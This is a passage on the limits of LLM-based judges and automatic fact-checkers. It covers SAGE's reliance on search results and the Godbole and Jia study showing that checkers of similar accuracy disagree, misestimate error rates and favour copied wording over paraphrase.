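The evidence SAGE retrieves may itself be poor. GPT-4o mini's agreement with people on the ambiguous questions varied from 0.70 to 0.91 depending on the search engine. SAGE also can't judge a website's credibility, so several pages that repeat the same false claim can mislead it. Language models may have written some of those pages. If a model similar to the judge wrote them, the search would return a mistake that both models share, and it would look like independent evidence. The SAGE experiments did not measure how often this happens.

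Other kinds of outside evidence can be harder to misread. In a study of 936 AI research agents, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*.

### Rankings from imperfect fact-checkers

Automatic fact-checkers with similar accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong, even when the evidence is fixed. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on claims paired with the documents that were supposed to support them. The best two were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small open model, with an average accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%. Both averages count supported and unsupported claims equally.

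On five of the 14 sets of claims, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. They also made different kinds of mistakes. On claims from ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke's rates were nearly the reverse. Developers looking for a chatbot's errors could therefore end up fixing different problems depending on which checker they used.

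These differences also affect estimates of how often a system makes mistakes. On one set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the best system's error rate by 12.3 points and another checker overestimated it by 11.2, although they were equally accurate. The gaps grew when a single wrong claim made the whole summary count as wrong.

Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight sets of claims. The checker Bespoke gave the wrong result for 20% of the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo for 26%, either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that the human labels showed. No checker reversed a significant difference, so these checkers are safer for detecting large gaps than for ranking systems of similar quality.

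Some of the mistakes consistently favour copied wording over paraphrase. The checkers often accepted unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document, and often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. A system that copies its sources could therefore outrank an equally accurate one that paraphrases them, and averaging over more claims would not remove this bias.

Godbole and Jia reduced the errors in the estimated rates by using human-labelled claims to adjust how readily a checker accepts a claim. Because the checkers' errors varied so much between datasets, Godbole and Jia recommend checking a sample by hand before using a checker on a new subject or system.
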